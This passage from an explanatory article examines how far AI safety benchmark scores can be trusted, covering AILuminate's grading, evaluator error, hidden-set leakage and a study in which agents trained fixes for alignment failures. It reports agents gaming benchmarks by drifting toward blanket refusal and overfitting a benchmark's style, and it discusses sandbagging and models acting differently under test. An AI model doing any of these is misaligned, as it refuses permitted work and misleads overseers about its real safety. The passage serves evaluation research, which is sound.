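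Only the top grade, "Excellent", has a fixed threshold of at most 0.1% of responses violating the standard. The other four grades compare a system with a reference, which is the worse of the two best-scoring open models with fewer than 15 billion parameters. A system with no more than half the reference's violation rate gets "Very Good", and one with at least three times that rate gets "Poor".

An "Excellent" grade can't certify a true violation rate of 0.1%. On 12,000 prompts, the grade allows 12 violations, and the KL formula puts the true rate at no more than 0.20% if the developer has had no feedback. A full report contains an overall grade and one for each of 12 hazards. Coarse grades limit how much each report reveals about the test set, but 13 five-way grades still carry up to 30 bits. If the developer revises the model after one report and the new version has 12 violations, the upper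 limit rises to 0.46%. The grade for a single hazard rests on only 1,000 prompts, so a system with no violations in that category could still have a true rate of 0.37%.

Ghosh and colleagues think the largest source of error is mistakes by the evaluator, a group of language models that judge each response. MLCommons tuned the evaluator to miss as few violations as possible, even though this causes many false alarms, so it too treats a false pass as worse than a false fail. Comparing each system with a reference cancels much of the resulting bias, but the fixed 0.1% threshold for "Excellent" involves no such comparison. If the evaluator wrongly flagged one safe response in 1,000, a system with no real violations would already reach that threshold.

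In the 5,000-prompt design, people could check the 20 or 30 flagged responses in an afternoon. Missed violations are much harder to rule out. If reviewers read 500 randomly chosen responses that the evaluator had accepted and found no violations, the evaluator could still be missing violations in up to 0.7% of accepted responses, which is more than the hidden test's entire allowance of 0.5%.

Other safety tests hide their prompts but publish precise scores. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* keeps its benchmark items private to keep them out of training data, and reports results such as 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon on chemical misuse. Gray Swan tests new releases, so a developer that sees only the published figures gets one score per benchmark for each release. Each score reveals at most about 10 bits of information about the hidden items, so the leak is slow, but it accumulates over a series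 of models.

### Separate benchmarks for AI researchers

Chen and colleagues used separate benchmarks instead of limited feedback in their August 2026 study, in which Claude agents worked on ten alignment failures in small models. Besides the benchmarks the agents tried to improve on, the researchers used a held-out benchmark for each failure and three tests of general ability.

The agents were scored on how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result their method closed. The researchers combined the benchmark scores with a geometric mean, so a method that failed to improve on just one benchmark scored zero overall. Chen and colleagues report that the best methods closed from 26% of the gap, for sycophancy, to 96%, for reward hacking.

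The error margin on those figures is too wide to be useful. The benchmarks averaged about 200 test examples, so Hoeffding's formula gives a margin of 9.6 points even for one model with no feedback.

The held-out results are much better evidence, and on them the leading method beat the untrained model for all ten failures. The researchers stored the held-out data under a user account that the agents' processes could not read. In most cases the held-out benchmark was also a different kind of test from the others. For prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions planted in its data, the held-out benchmark tested models that use software tools. The one for power seeking was less independent because it used unseen games from a benchmark the agents had already worked on.

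Chen and colleagues then used the held-out scores to choose among the leading methods, so those scores became part of the selection. For the final check they used Petri, which they had not used to select anything in these runs. In Petri, one language model tries to provoke bad behaviour in another over several turns. The chosen methods did better than the untrained models on almost every failure and conversation length.

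Their check on general ability reversed the burden of proof used in the design above. It rejected a method only if the trained model's 95% confidence interval lay entirely below the untrained model's. With 200 to 300 questions per test, a drop of up to about 11 points could pass. A small sample therefore made it easier for a model to pass, whereas it makes passing harder in the 5,000-prompt design. Scores for following precise instructions fell for all ten chosen methods, by 9.5 to 12 points in five cases.

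### What limiting feedback can't fix

Chen and colleagues also tested agents working on a single benchmark. A method for resisting prompt injection closed 71% of the gap on the benchmark the agents could see. It closed 2% on a second benchmark and −12% on a third, where it made the model worse. The agents may have fitted the style of the visible benchmark rather than its particular test items. If so, new items in the same style would have shown the same gain, and neither a one-bit reply nor an untouched final set would have revealed the problem.

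The same applies to any shortcut that also works on new data, such as the ones agents found in Anthropic's April 2026 study. A model that refuses every request gets a perfect score on prompts that all deserve a refusal, however many new ones the operator draws. Chen and colleagues saw agents move toward blanket refusal when the agents worked on one jailbreak benchmark at a time. On one benchmark, the methods that failed a check for excessive refusal closed 95% of the gap, compared with 43% for those that passed. Some of the rejected models answered as few as 6% of harmless prompts.

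A scoring rule can also measure the wrong thing. Under AILuminate's standard, medical, legal, financial or electoral advice is acceptable if it comes with a disclaimer, and the evaluators don't check whether the advice is correct. A developer could add a disclaimer to every response and lower the measured failure rate without improving any advice. A developer with a copy of the evaluator could also use it to filter the model's responses, so MLCommons keeps the details of the evaluator secret. It also discourages techniques that raise the score without a matching gain in safety, and may exclude systems that use them.

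The guarantee covers only prompts drawn at random from the same fixed pool as the 5,000 test prompts, whereas an attacker looks for prompts on which a particular model fails. AILuminate tests single exchanges, and none of its prompts imitates an expert who adapts an attack to the model. Ghosh and colleagues expect such an expert to get a much higher rate of unsafe responses. They cite early work by PRISM Eval, a company that tests models by attacking them, in which the success rate of prompts rose from 8% to 78% in fewer than five rounds of improvement.

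The margin also does not cover a model that behaves differently when it recognises a test. All 10,000 hidden and final prompts share the features that make them look like a test, so the two scores would agree and both would be misleading. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) fitted a statistical model to the results of 192 language models on eight safety benchmarks. They found that unusual patterns of answers can reveal simple forms of sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs below its ability. The method can also detect that a company has swapped the model behind its interface. They do not claim that it can detect more sophisticated deception.

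Anthropic acknowledges that a failure may be so rare or so new that nobody has built a benchmark for it. If no prompt in the operator's pool triggers a failure, that failure doesn't affect the score on the practice, hidden or final set, and the published upper limit doesn't cover it.
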